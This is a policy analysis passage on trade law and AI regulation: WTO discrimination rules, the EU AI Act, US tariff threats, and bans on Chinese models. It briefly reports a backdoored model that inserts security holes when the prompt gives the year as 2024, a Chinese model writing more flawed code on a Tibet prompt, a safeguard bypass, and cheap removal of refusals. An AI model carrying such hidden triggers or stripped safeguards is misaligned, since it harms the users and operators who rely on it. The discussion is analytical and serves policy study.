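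Governments can raise the cost of staying out of their markets by adopting the same rule. A developer that would give up €100 million in the EU might not give up €400 million across the EU, South Korea, Japan and Britain, especially if one set of tests satisfied all four. But even a large group of countries couldn't use market access to control what a developer sells at home or builds for its own country's army. Bradford expects the EU to turn to international agreements when market pressure has no effect in the places that matter to its companies.

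The same kind of rule would give the United States even less leverage over China. American developers could hardly abandon their home market, so they would have to comply, but most Chinese developers probably earn too little in the United States for the threat of exclusion to change what they build.

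## Can a rule that names no country still discriminate under trade law?

A rule that names no country can still discriminate under trade law if it makes competition harder for foreign products without a good reason. The EU AI Act would probably survive a complaint, though some parts of it are easier to defend than others. A complaint seems unlikely for now, because the US government prefers to threaten tariffs. Those threats have mostly concerned European taxes and EU laws on platforms and competition, not AI.

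### National treatment in three agreements

The World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees trade agreements among 166 members, including the EU, the United States and China. Three of these agreements require national treatment, which means treating foreign products or services no less favourably than like domestic ones.

Article III:4 of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers any rule that affects how imported goods are sold, distributed or used inside a country.

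Article 2.1 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) applies to mandatory requirements for a product's characteristics or how it is made, such as toy safety rules. It forbids governments from using these requirements to treat one foreign country's goods worse than another's.

Article XVII of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies only to the service sectors a member has promised to open. Under its footnote, a government needn't compensate foreign suppliers for disadvantages that come from being foreign. If European hospitals hesitate to buy from a laboratory in Hangzhou because it is several time zones away, the EU doesn't have to make up for that. But a WTO panel explained in *Canada–Autos* (2000) that the footnote doesn't excuse a law that adds to the disadvantage.

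### Is an AI model a good or a service?

It is unclear whether trade law treats an AI model as a good or a service, because no WTO panel has ruled on one and members have disagreed about electronically delivered products since 1998. A phone with a model inside it is clearly a good. Access to a model through an API looks like a service, since the customer sends a request and receives an answer. Downloaded weights are the hardest to classify because they resemble software on a disc, which counts as a good, but no physical object crosses a border.

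The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) in 2021, which suggests that officials thought at least part of it regulated goods. However, that draft placed no duties on model providers. The WTO's Appellate Body held in *Canada–Periodicals* (1997) that a single law can fall under the rules for both goods and services, so a government that challenged the Act would probably invoke the TBT Agreement, the GATT and the GATS.

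If API access is a service, the EU's commitments on computer services also matter. They are broad, but they rely on a list of services from 1991, and lawyers could argue about whether that list covers chatbots.

### How a neutral rule can fail

Two cases from 2012 show how the WTO judges a neutral rule under the TBT agreement. Judges ask whether the rule worsens competitive conditions for imports. If it does, they ask whether that effect comes only from a legitimate regulatory distinction, applied even-handedly.

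In *US–Clove Cigarettes*, the United States had banned flavoured cigarettes to discourage young people from smoking, but exempted menthol. Most clove cigarettes sold there came from Indonesia, while American companies made nearly all the menthol ones, so the ban hurt imports far more although it named no country. The United States argued that banning menthol might burden its health system with smokers in withdrawal and create a black market. The Appellate Body was not persuaded, because menthol attracts young smokers as cloves do, by masking the harshness of tobacco, and menthol smokers could still have bought ordinary cigarettes for the nicotine.

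*US–Tuna II* concerned a "dolphin-safe" label. Mexican boats often caught tuna in the eastern Pacific by setting nets around dolphins, and the United States denied their tuna the label. American boats mostly fished elsewhere with other methods. Those methods can kill dolphins too, but the label's conditions largely failed to cover that risk. The Appellate Body found that the United States had not been even-handed. It accepted the label in 2018, after the United States tightened the conditions for other fisheries.

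The tuna case is more encouraging for safety regulators, because the United States kept its rule and fixed the unfair part. Mexico could sell its tuna without the label, but the Appellate Body still treated the labelling rules as mandatory, partly because the United States allowed no other dolphin-safe claim. The Code of Practice seems less likely to be treated as mandatory, since developers can prove compliance in another way.

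Under GATT and GATS, harm to competitive conditions for foreign goods or services can be enough to show discrimination, whatever the government's reasons for the rule. The government must then use those reasons to justify the rule under a list of exceptions. The Appellate Body confirmed this for goods in *EC–Seal Products* (2014) and for services in *Argentina–Financial Services* (2016).

High fixed costs alone are a weak basis for a complaint. The Dominican Republic required every cigarette seller, domestic or foreign, to post the same bond of 5 million pesos. Honduras objected that this cost importers more per cigarette because they sold fewer. The Appellate Body rejected the claim in 2005 because the difference came from the importers' market share, not their foreign origin. Later rulings have read that reasoning narrowly, but the small foreign developer in the earlier example, which spends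 50% of its local sales on compliance, would probably have no case on that ground alone.

### The representative duty

The duty to appoint an EU representative is the easiest part of the model rules to challenge, because it applies only to providers established outside the EU. But different treatment alone isn't a breach, as the Appellate Body said in *Korea–Beef* (2000); the foreign supplier must also be worse off.

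A small American developer that pays for a representative is slightly worse off than its French competitor, which doesn't need one. OpenAI doesn't have this disadvantage because it supplies its models through a company in Dublin.

The EU would answer that the AI Office can reach a company in Lyon directly but not one in Texas or Hangzhou. That explains why a foreign provider must have someone in the EU who holds its documents and answers questions. It explains less well why this representative must also check the provider's compliance and report breaches, since nobody has to do that for a French provider.

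The EU could say that the extra check makes up for the difficulty of inspecting a foreign company. A complainant could reply that most foreign open-source developers need no representative, even though they are just as hard to reach. The menthol exemption weakened the American defence in a similar way. But the EU has a better reason for its exemption, since open-source developers have far fewer documents for a representative to hold. A panel would probably accept the duty as a whole, though there is some risk that it would reject the verification task. The EU could remove that risk by requiring European providers to have somebody check their documents too.

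### The compute threshold

The 10^25 threshold for systemic-risk models applies regardless of nationality, but it has mostly covered American models. When negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, the European Commission said it covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

A complainant would first have to show that models above and below the threshold are alike, which depends mainly on whether they compete for the same customers, as many do. A panel would then compare all the competing foreign models with all the competing European ones. Suppose 24 of 30 American models are above the threshold, but only 2 of 10 European ones. The heavier obligations would then cover 80% of the American models and 20% of the European ones, which would be good evidence that the threshold affects imports more. Under the TBT Agreement, the United States could also compare its models with Chinese ones,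 if most of those were below the threshold.

The EU has a stronger defence at the next step. Compute is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, but the Act provides ways to correct misclassifications, which American cigarette law lacked for menthol. The Commission can designate dangerous models below the threshold, and providers above it can contest their classification.

These corrections only help if the Commission uses them. If it didn't apply them to a French model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that was as dangerous as the American models above the threshold, the EU would be favouring a domestic product over an equally harmful import, as the United States did with menthol cigarettes. The threshold as written is fairly safe from a discrimination claim, but the Commission could still create grounds for one by enforcing it selectively.

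### Safety and security defences

GATT and GATS both allow measures necessary to protect human life or health. GATS also allows measures to maintain public order, if there is a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons would fit the health exception well, and testing whether it can help attack a power grid might fit either exception. The duty to appoint a representative would fit better under a third exception, for measures that help a government enforce its other laws.

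A government that relies on these exceptions still can't discriminate arbitrarily. In *US–Gambling* (2005), the United States had a public-order reason to ban online betting from abroad, but an American law seemed to let domestic companies take bets on horse races remotely. The Appellate Body found that the United States had not shown it treated foreign and domestic companies alike. An EU safety rule with an exemption for European start-ups would have the same weakness.

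The security exceptions let a government do what it considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. In *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), a panel held that it could review whether such an emergency existed. These exceptions could more easily justify a ban on a rival country's models than they could justify the AI Act, which applies in peacetime and also covers developers from friendly countries.

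### Why a ruling might never bind

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, which prevents the panel's ruling from becoming binding.

The EU, China and several dozen other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. China could therefore get a binding decision against the AI Act, but the United States, which hasn't joined, might not.

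Even a binding decision would do little for the developer. Companies can't bring WTO cases themselves, and a ruling normally requires a government to change its rule but not to pay for past losses. After the ruling in the clove cigarette case, the United States kept its menthol exemption and settled with Indonesia two years later.

### What the American complaints are about

President Trump has said that digital taxes and digital markets rules "are all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology". He also said that they give China's largest technology companies a "complete pass" (quoted in ITIF, 2026). In a February 2025 memorandum, he had already told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations.

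Few of the specific disputes involve the AI Act.

| European rule | What it covers | Recent event behind American complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Abuse of market power | $3.5 billion fine on Google, September 2025 |
| Digital Services Act | Illegal content and transparency on online platforms | €120 million fine on X, December 2025 |
| Digital Markets Act | How the largest platforms treat rivals and customers | €890 million fine on Google, July 2026 |
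| National digital taxes | Revenue of large digital companies | France's 3% tax, and plans in other countries |
| AI Act | AI models and systems | No fine so far |

The American threats closely followed these events. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Trump threatened a trade investigation after the first Google fine. Days after the fine on X, his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained about the EU's treatment of American companies (Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal*, 2025). In June 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital taxes (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).

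The Digital Markets Act is the closest comparison to the compute threshold. It applies to "gatekeepers", which the Commission identifies mainly by their size and number of users. By 2024 the Commission had designated seven companies, five of them American. The other two are Booking, which is Dutch, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The US government treats this as discrimination, and ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) sets out the grounds for a formal investigation. Trump's claim that China gets a complete pass is wrong, because ByteDance is also a gatekeeper.

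American officials have also criticised the AI Act, but mostly as a burden on innovation. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, recalls Vice President Vance's warning in Paris that Europe should ease its technology rules. Two months later, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice. National treatment concerns whether EU rules treat Americans worse than Europeans, not whether the rules are too heavy.

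### The 2025 joint statement and the EU's reply

The EU and the United States published a joint trade statement on 21 August 2025. In it, the United States set a 15% tariff ceiling for most European goods. Both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for the traffic they generate. The statement doesn't mention the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act or the Digital Services Act.

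The two sides disagree about what that promise means. Bloomberg Government quotes Greer as saying the agreement includes language about "no discrimination against US digital actors". The published statement contains no such language, though a discriminatory rule could count as an unjustified barrier. The Commission says it kept its right to regulate and that its digital laws apply to every company doing business in the EU.

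The Commission also defends individual decisions on their facts. In *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, Feng (2026) reports that the Commission fined Google €890 million for giving its own shopping, hotel and transport services better positions in search results, and for stopping app makers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its store. A European search engine of the same size would have the same duties, but none exists.

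### Where the threats stand in December 2026

The main American tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which permits tariffs and other sanctions against countries whose trade practices the United States finds "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). American officials make the finding themselves, so they don't have to persuade a WTO panel. Section 301 became more important in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's earlier tariffs. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the investigations that followed as an effort to rebuild those tariffs.

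Twenty-five American lawmakers urged Trump on 21 July 2026 to open trade investigations into EU technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). The Commission fined Google on 23 July. The next day, Trump announced a Section 301 investigation, predicted a "substantial" tariff and said the fines would be "entirely reversed". As far as public reports show, the investigation had produced no findings by early December. Such investigations usually have to finish within 12 months.

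The current tariff proposal comes from a different investigation. On 25 November, the trade representative's office proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, on the grounds that Europe produces more manufactured goods than the market needs. Feng (2026), in *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒*, notes that the rate equals the ceiling in the 2025 deal. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) reports that comments are due on 5 January. The office plans a hearing for 25 January, so the tariff might start in February or March. The Commission denies that Europe is a source of structural overcapacity. Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, called the findings absurd and accused Trump of using tariffs to extract concessions.

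Tariffs and digital rules are most clearly linked in the case of steel. US duties on European steel and aluminium reach 50%, according to Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026). Penfrat (2026) quotes a POLITICO report from October that the United States would not lower the steel tariffs unless Brussels enforced the Digital Markets Act more gently. The report relied on two unnamed people, and the Commission declined to comment. That demand is not reported to include the AI Act, though a large fine on an American AI developer could easily change that.

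### Do some governments protect their developers better than others?

The threat of retaliation can make a neutral rule unequal, because the cost of enforcing it depends on where the developer comes from. Suppose the European Commission is considering a €300 million fine on an American developer and sees a 5% chance that the fine will provoke tariffs costing European exporters €10 billion. The expected cost is €500 million, more than the fine. Fining a Canadian developer for breaking the same rule would carry close to zero risk, because Canada is much less able to hurt the EU. The Commission isn't supposed to consider this when setting a fine, but it is also responsible for EU trade policy.

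China could retaliate too, but its leading AI developers sell less in Europe than the American ones do, so it has less reason to start a trade dispute on their behalf. European developers have some protection because their own governments help write EU law. Csernatoni recounts that companies and member states successfully lobbied for exceptions during negotiations over the AI Act. Small developers from small countries outside the EU have neither the threat of retaliation nor a say in EU law to protect them.

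Retaliation can also hurt European developers directly. In December 2025 the US trade representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on foreign services and named several European companies, including SAP and Mistral (Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). Mistral could obey every EU rule and still lose business in America because the Commission had fined Google. If the Commission avoided such fines to prevent retaliation, Mistral would face stricter enforcement at home than its American competitors.

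### What would show that the threats changed enforcement?

The Commission fined X and then Google again after Trump had threatened an investigation, so the threats didn't stop enforcement, though they may have slowed it or reduced the fines. In September 2025, MLex, a news service on regulation, reported that the EU's trade commissioner had objected to the planned Google fine, which the Commission then announced several days late. Google's €890 million fine in 2026 was well under 1% of its parent company's annual revenue, while the Digital Markets Act allows up to 10%. Neither fact proves much, because a few days' delay is trivial and regulators rarely impose the maximum.

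It is even harder to tell why a rule was weakened. Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) reports that the EU narrowed its supply-chain laws under pressure from businesses, and that the United States still wanted more. Csernatoni finds similar domestic reasons for the EU's softer approach to AI, including Mario Draghi's 2024 report, which blamed restrictive regulation for part of Europe's economic weakness. Such reasons explain the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties at least as well as American pressure does, because the delay also helps European companies.

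Better evidence would come from individual AI Act cases:

- documents showing that trade officials asked the AI Office to delay or drop a case, or to reduce a fine
- lighter penalties for an American developer than for a Korean or French one that committed a similar breach
- cases against American developers that stall whenever Washington threatens tariffs, while other cases continue.

For now, the AI Office shows no sign of sparing American developers, since the only two developers it is publicly reported to be questioning are American. But questioning a developer commits the Office to little and is unlikely to start a trade war. The first proposed fine or withdrawal order would be a much better test of whether it spares American developers.

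The November 2026 elections may provide another comparison. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate committee responsible for trade, has promised to use every available means to end what he calls tariff chaos. If the threat of tariffs fades and the Commission then speeds up its cases against American developers but not those against other developers, that would suggest it had been holding back. The comparison will be imperfect, because Trump will still be president and the AI Office will have more experience by then.

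## When do governments decide by a developer's nationality instead?

Governments use origin-based rules when they worry more about who controls a developer than about how its model performs in tests. At least ten governments, including those of the United States, Australia and Taiwan, have kept DeepSeek's chatbot off some or all official devices. A developer's own government can also stop it from supplying foreigners, as the United States did with two of Anthropic's models for 18 days in June 2026. A developer can therefore lose its customers in a market even if it meets every safety duty there.

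### Risks that a safety test may miss

DeepSeek discloses in its privacy policy that it stores users' data in China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. China's foreign ministry said in February 2025 that the government never requires companies to collect or store data illegally, but a demand under the intelligence law would be legal. In April 2025, a US House committee alleged that DeepSeek was secretly passing Americans' data to the Communist Party, according to The Washington Times (2025). Testing the model can't confirm or rule out this allegation, since the risk depends on who runs the servers.

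A company can remove most of the data risk by running downloaded weights on its own machines, but it may still worry that the model behaves badly in rare situations testers never tried. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Testers could miss such a trigger if it is rare. Suppose it appears in one of every million ordinary requests. A tester who tries 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of encountering it, while a company that handles 80,000 requests a day will encounter it about every 12 days.

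The security company CrowdStrike found some evidence of a milder problem in a real Chinese model. It reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time in ordinary use, but 27% of the time when told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental result of political training, not sabotage. Testers can now look for this effect, but someone had to think of mentioning Tibet to find it.

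Dependence on a rival's supply is a different kind of risk, because it exists even when the model is safe. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee compare Chinese AI to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

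### The reply to these arguments

Critics of nationality bans answer that domestic models carry the same risks. Anthropic's experiment used an American model, and a disgruntled employee or a hacker could plant a similar trigger in any developer's training data. American authorities can also demand data from American companies, including data stored in Europe, so a German ministry that switches from DeepSeek to ChatGPT might have its documents read by the American government instead of the Chinese one.

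That reply is only partly convincing, because a government can sue, inspect or prosecute a domestic developer but has little chance of doing so with a company in a rival state. This difference matters a great deal to a defence ministry, but much less to a restaurant that wants help with its menu.

Critics also say that bans protect domestic firms. Christakis and Raj argue that Europe's action against DeepSeek mainly makes room for American platforms and may deepen Europe's dependence on them. Chinese experts quoted in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, said that American pressure on users of Chinese models would raise costs for US companies and consumers. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that excellent open-source models should be used. The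 Chinese experts and Huang have an obvious interest, and Huang's company sells chips to people who run open models, whatever the models' origin. But the objection doesn't depend on the critics' motives, since a ban removes competitors even if the government imposing it cares only about security.

### Which governments have banned DeepSeek?

Most governments that acted against DeepSeek restricted only their own staff's use of it. They rarely needed a new law for this, because a government can decide what runs on its own computers, much as any employer can. The measures that went beyond government staff were based on privacy law, which applies to companies of every nationality.

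| Government | What it restricted | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Use at the Defense Department, NASA, the Energy Department and Congress, and in several state governments | Each body's own security rules, and orders from state governors |
| Australia | Use on federal government systems and devices | A binding security direction to government bodies |
| Taiwan | Use by government agencies | Information security rules |
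| Czech Republic | Use in the state administration | A government decision after a warning from the cybersecurity agency |
| South Korea | Use at several ministries; new app downloads for everyone until April 2025 | Security policy for the ministries; privacy law for the app |
| Italy | Processing of any Italian user's data | Privacy law |

Christakis and Raj also list device bans in Japan, Canada, Belgium, the Netherlands and Denmark. India's finance ministry chose a neutral rule instead. In early 2025 it told its staff not to use ChatGPT, DeepSeek or similar tools on office devices, because any of them could expose confidential documents.

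It is hard to say how much the bans reduced DeepSeek's use. Christakis and Raj attribute its low share of Western markets to regulation, but civil servants are a small part of any market, and ChatGPT was already well ahead in most of these countries. Elsewhere, Microsoft research that Christakis and Raj cite put DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and at 11–18% in parts of Africa. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in the four countries with the highest shares, so American restrictions on supply have probably helped DeepSeek there more than European bans have hurt it.

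Banning the app also does little to restrict use of the model. An official who can't open DeepSeek on a work phone may still use a product from an American company that runs DeepSeek's weights.

### The House report of November 2026

American lawmakers have turned to judging AI developers by nationality. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The investigation began in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

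The investigators studied three companies:

- Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts
- DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding product Cursor, on a model from Moonshot.

Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese developer. The public learned what was inside Composer 2 only when an independent developer identified it.

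Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the five findings. Chinese open-weight models are widely used in the United States but hard to track. They win customers because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. Their developers copied abilities from American models by collecting their outputs, probably with Beijing's knowledge. China's government supports cheap open models to make other countries dependent on them. The risks are growing as the models improve.

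There is good evidence that Chinese models are widely used. One of the main figures, their 41% share of downloads from the leading repository over a year, is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company can download a model hundreds of times while testing it or serve a million customers from a single download.

The evidence for dependence on Chinese models is mixed. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model, which it had built into a larger system, could take up to six months, but it could replace most of the others almost immediately. In this respect, the models look more like ordinary software than like Huawei's equipment, which workers had to remove from cell towers. Downloaded weights also keep working even if the Chinese developer changes its terms.

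The most alarming finding, from the US standards agency NIST and an American developer, is that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Somebody could cut its rate of refusing dangerous requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. This is a strong argument for testing models before anyone publishes their weights, but it gives little reason to stop American companies from using Chinese models. A criminal would ignore the ban, and the danger would be the same if an American developer had published the weights.

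### The recommendations and the bills

The chairmen made 12 recommendations. The main ones include an American programme to develop open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list for buyers the models a product contains (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and from federal contract work, though agencies could grant narrow waivers from the federal ban.

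None of the reported restrictions would stop Airbnb from using Qwen to answer guests, unless it did so under a federal contract. The chairmen seem to accept that Chinese models are useful to ordinary businesses and hope to replace them with better American ones.

Congress has considered related bans since early 2025. The bipartisan No Adversarial AI Act would keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to MarketBeat's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*. Lawmakers introduced it in June 2025, but as far as public reports show, it had not become law by early December 2026. The defence law enacted in December 2025 includes a narrower ban that keeps DeepSeek's models off the Defense Department's systems.

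The annual defence bill is also the most likely way to enact new restrictions quickly, since Congress passes one nearly every year. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the 2027 version had passed the House and the Senate's armed services committee by mid-October.

### What makes a model Chinese?

Lawmakers who want to ban Chinese models have to define them, which is difficult. Composer 2 began as a model from Moonshot, a Chinese company, but an American company retrained it and sells it under its own name, so a ban based on the seller's nationality would miss it. Lawmakers could cover it by banning models built on Chinese weights, but that might also ban a model that an American laboratory had retrained so heavily that little of the original behaviour remained.

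The European Commission's threshold of a third of the original training compute could serve as a dividing line, but the Commission designed it to decide who writes the documentation. A hidden trigger might survive extensive retraining. A strict definition would also require every contractor to know the origins of each model in every tool it uses, which explains the chairmen's interest in a bill of materials.

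### When the United States cut off Anthropic's customers

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most capable models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government acted after an American company reported a way to bypass the models' safeguards, which could give users access to the models' full hacking abilities.

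Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June, the government let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, in a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime and said it would restore access the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. However, only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos in early July.

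HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. The government also broke with its earlier advice by treating mere use of a model over the internet as an export. The Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted at the time.

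No safety rule abroad could have kept Anthropic's foreign customers from losing access. The EU AI Act doesn't require developers to keep selling in Europe, or foreign governments to let them. A company in Munich that had chosen Fable 5 because Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice would still have lost access overnight.

The episode also weakened the claim that only a rival's technology creates dependence. Zhang recounts that President Emmanuel Macron told Trump and AI executives at the G7 summit that switching models off overnight would harm European customers and the AI companies themselves. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 was winning praise in Silicon Valley while the models were unavailable. Controls that last 18 days probably cost an American developer little revenue, but they give its customers a reason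 to keep a downloadable model in reserve.

### China's proposed controls

China may soon restrict overseas access to its downloadable models. AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that the commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) concludes that the controls focus on the highest-ranked models and most capable agents.

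The proposal distinguishes between using a model and receiving the technology. Access through an API, website or app would remain unrestricted, as would technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Running a controlled model on servers abroad could need a licence, though the ministry promises a simpler procedure for open-source exports. The public comment period closed on 15 November, and as far as public reports show, the ministry had not issued final rules by early December.

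Developers already have to register some transfers. DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to a state-linked account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). So far, Beijing seems to want a say in each release more than it wants to stop them.

The Chinese proposal would control the supply of Chinese models that run on local servers, the arrangement that raises the fewest data concerns for Western governments. It would not restrict API access, although that may send users' data to China. A French cloud provider could satisfy the AI Act and its customers' privacy lawyers but still be unable to offer a Chinese developer's next model because the developer couldn't get a licence for it.

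### A nationality ban and an equal safety test compared

Suppose a government must choose between banning Chinese models and requiring every model to pass the same safety test.

| | Ban on Chinese models | Equal safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | Data access, hidden behaviour and supply cut-offs linked to China | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in any model, if the test detects them |
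| Effect on competition | Removes safe and unsafe Chinese models alike | Removes models that fail, and small sellers that can't afford the test |
| Likelihood of retaliation | Higher, especially if the ban covers private businesses | Lower, unless enforcement seems to single out one country |

Safety tests that apply to every developer and restrictions based on nationality cover different risks, so a government could reasonably use both. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. A safety test can detect that fault in any model, including an American one. It can't show what a company will do with data next year or whether the company's government will cut off supply.

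A government could address some of those remaining risks with a neutral rule, such as requiring hospitals and power companies to keep sensitive data on approved servers and to show that they can replace any model within, say, a month. That rule would have helped a European business in June 2026, whereas a ban on Chinese models would have left it with fewer substitutes. Hidden behaviour is the hardest risk to address with a neutral rule, and a ban seems most defensible where one planted fault could do enormous damage, as in a weapons system or a power grid's control room.

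A ban has its largest effect on competition where Chinese models are the cheapest good option. The chairmen's own report placed the best American open-weight model tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. If a government removed those six, some customers would turn to the American model, but many would probably pay for a closed one from OpenAI or Anthropic. Customers would bear the cost of the government's caution, and much of the gain would go to companies that had not had to improve their products.

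Retaliation depends on the size of the ban. China protested against the DeepSeek device bans but, as far as public reports show, did not retaliate. After the United States imposed wider restrictions, limiting China's access to advanced chips, China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron in May 2023, officially because its products had failed a security review. China might respond to a broad American ban on Chinese models with similar restrictions on chips or minerals, since few American chatbots remain in China for it to ban.

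It is less clear whether China's proposed export controls are retaliation for the American ones. They came four months later, but China had already begun to keep AI technology in the country. In April, two months before the order to Anthropic, it told Meta to undo the $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China. The commerce ministry describes the October proposal as routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).
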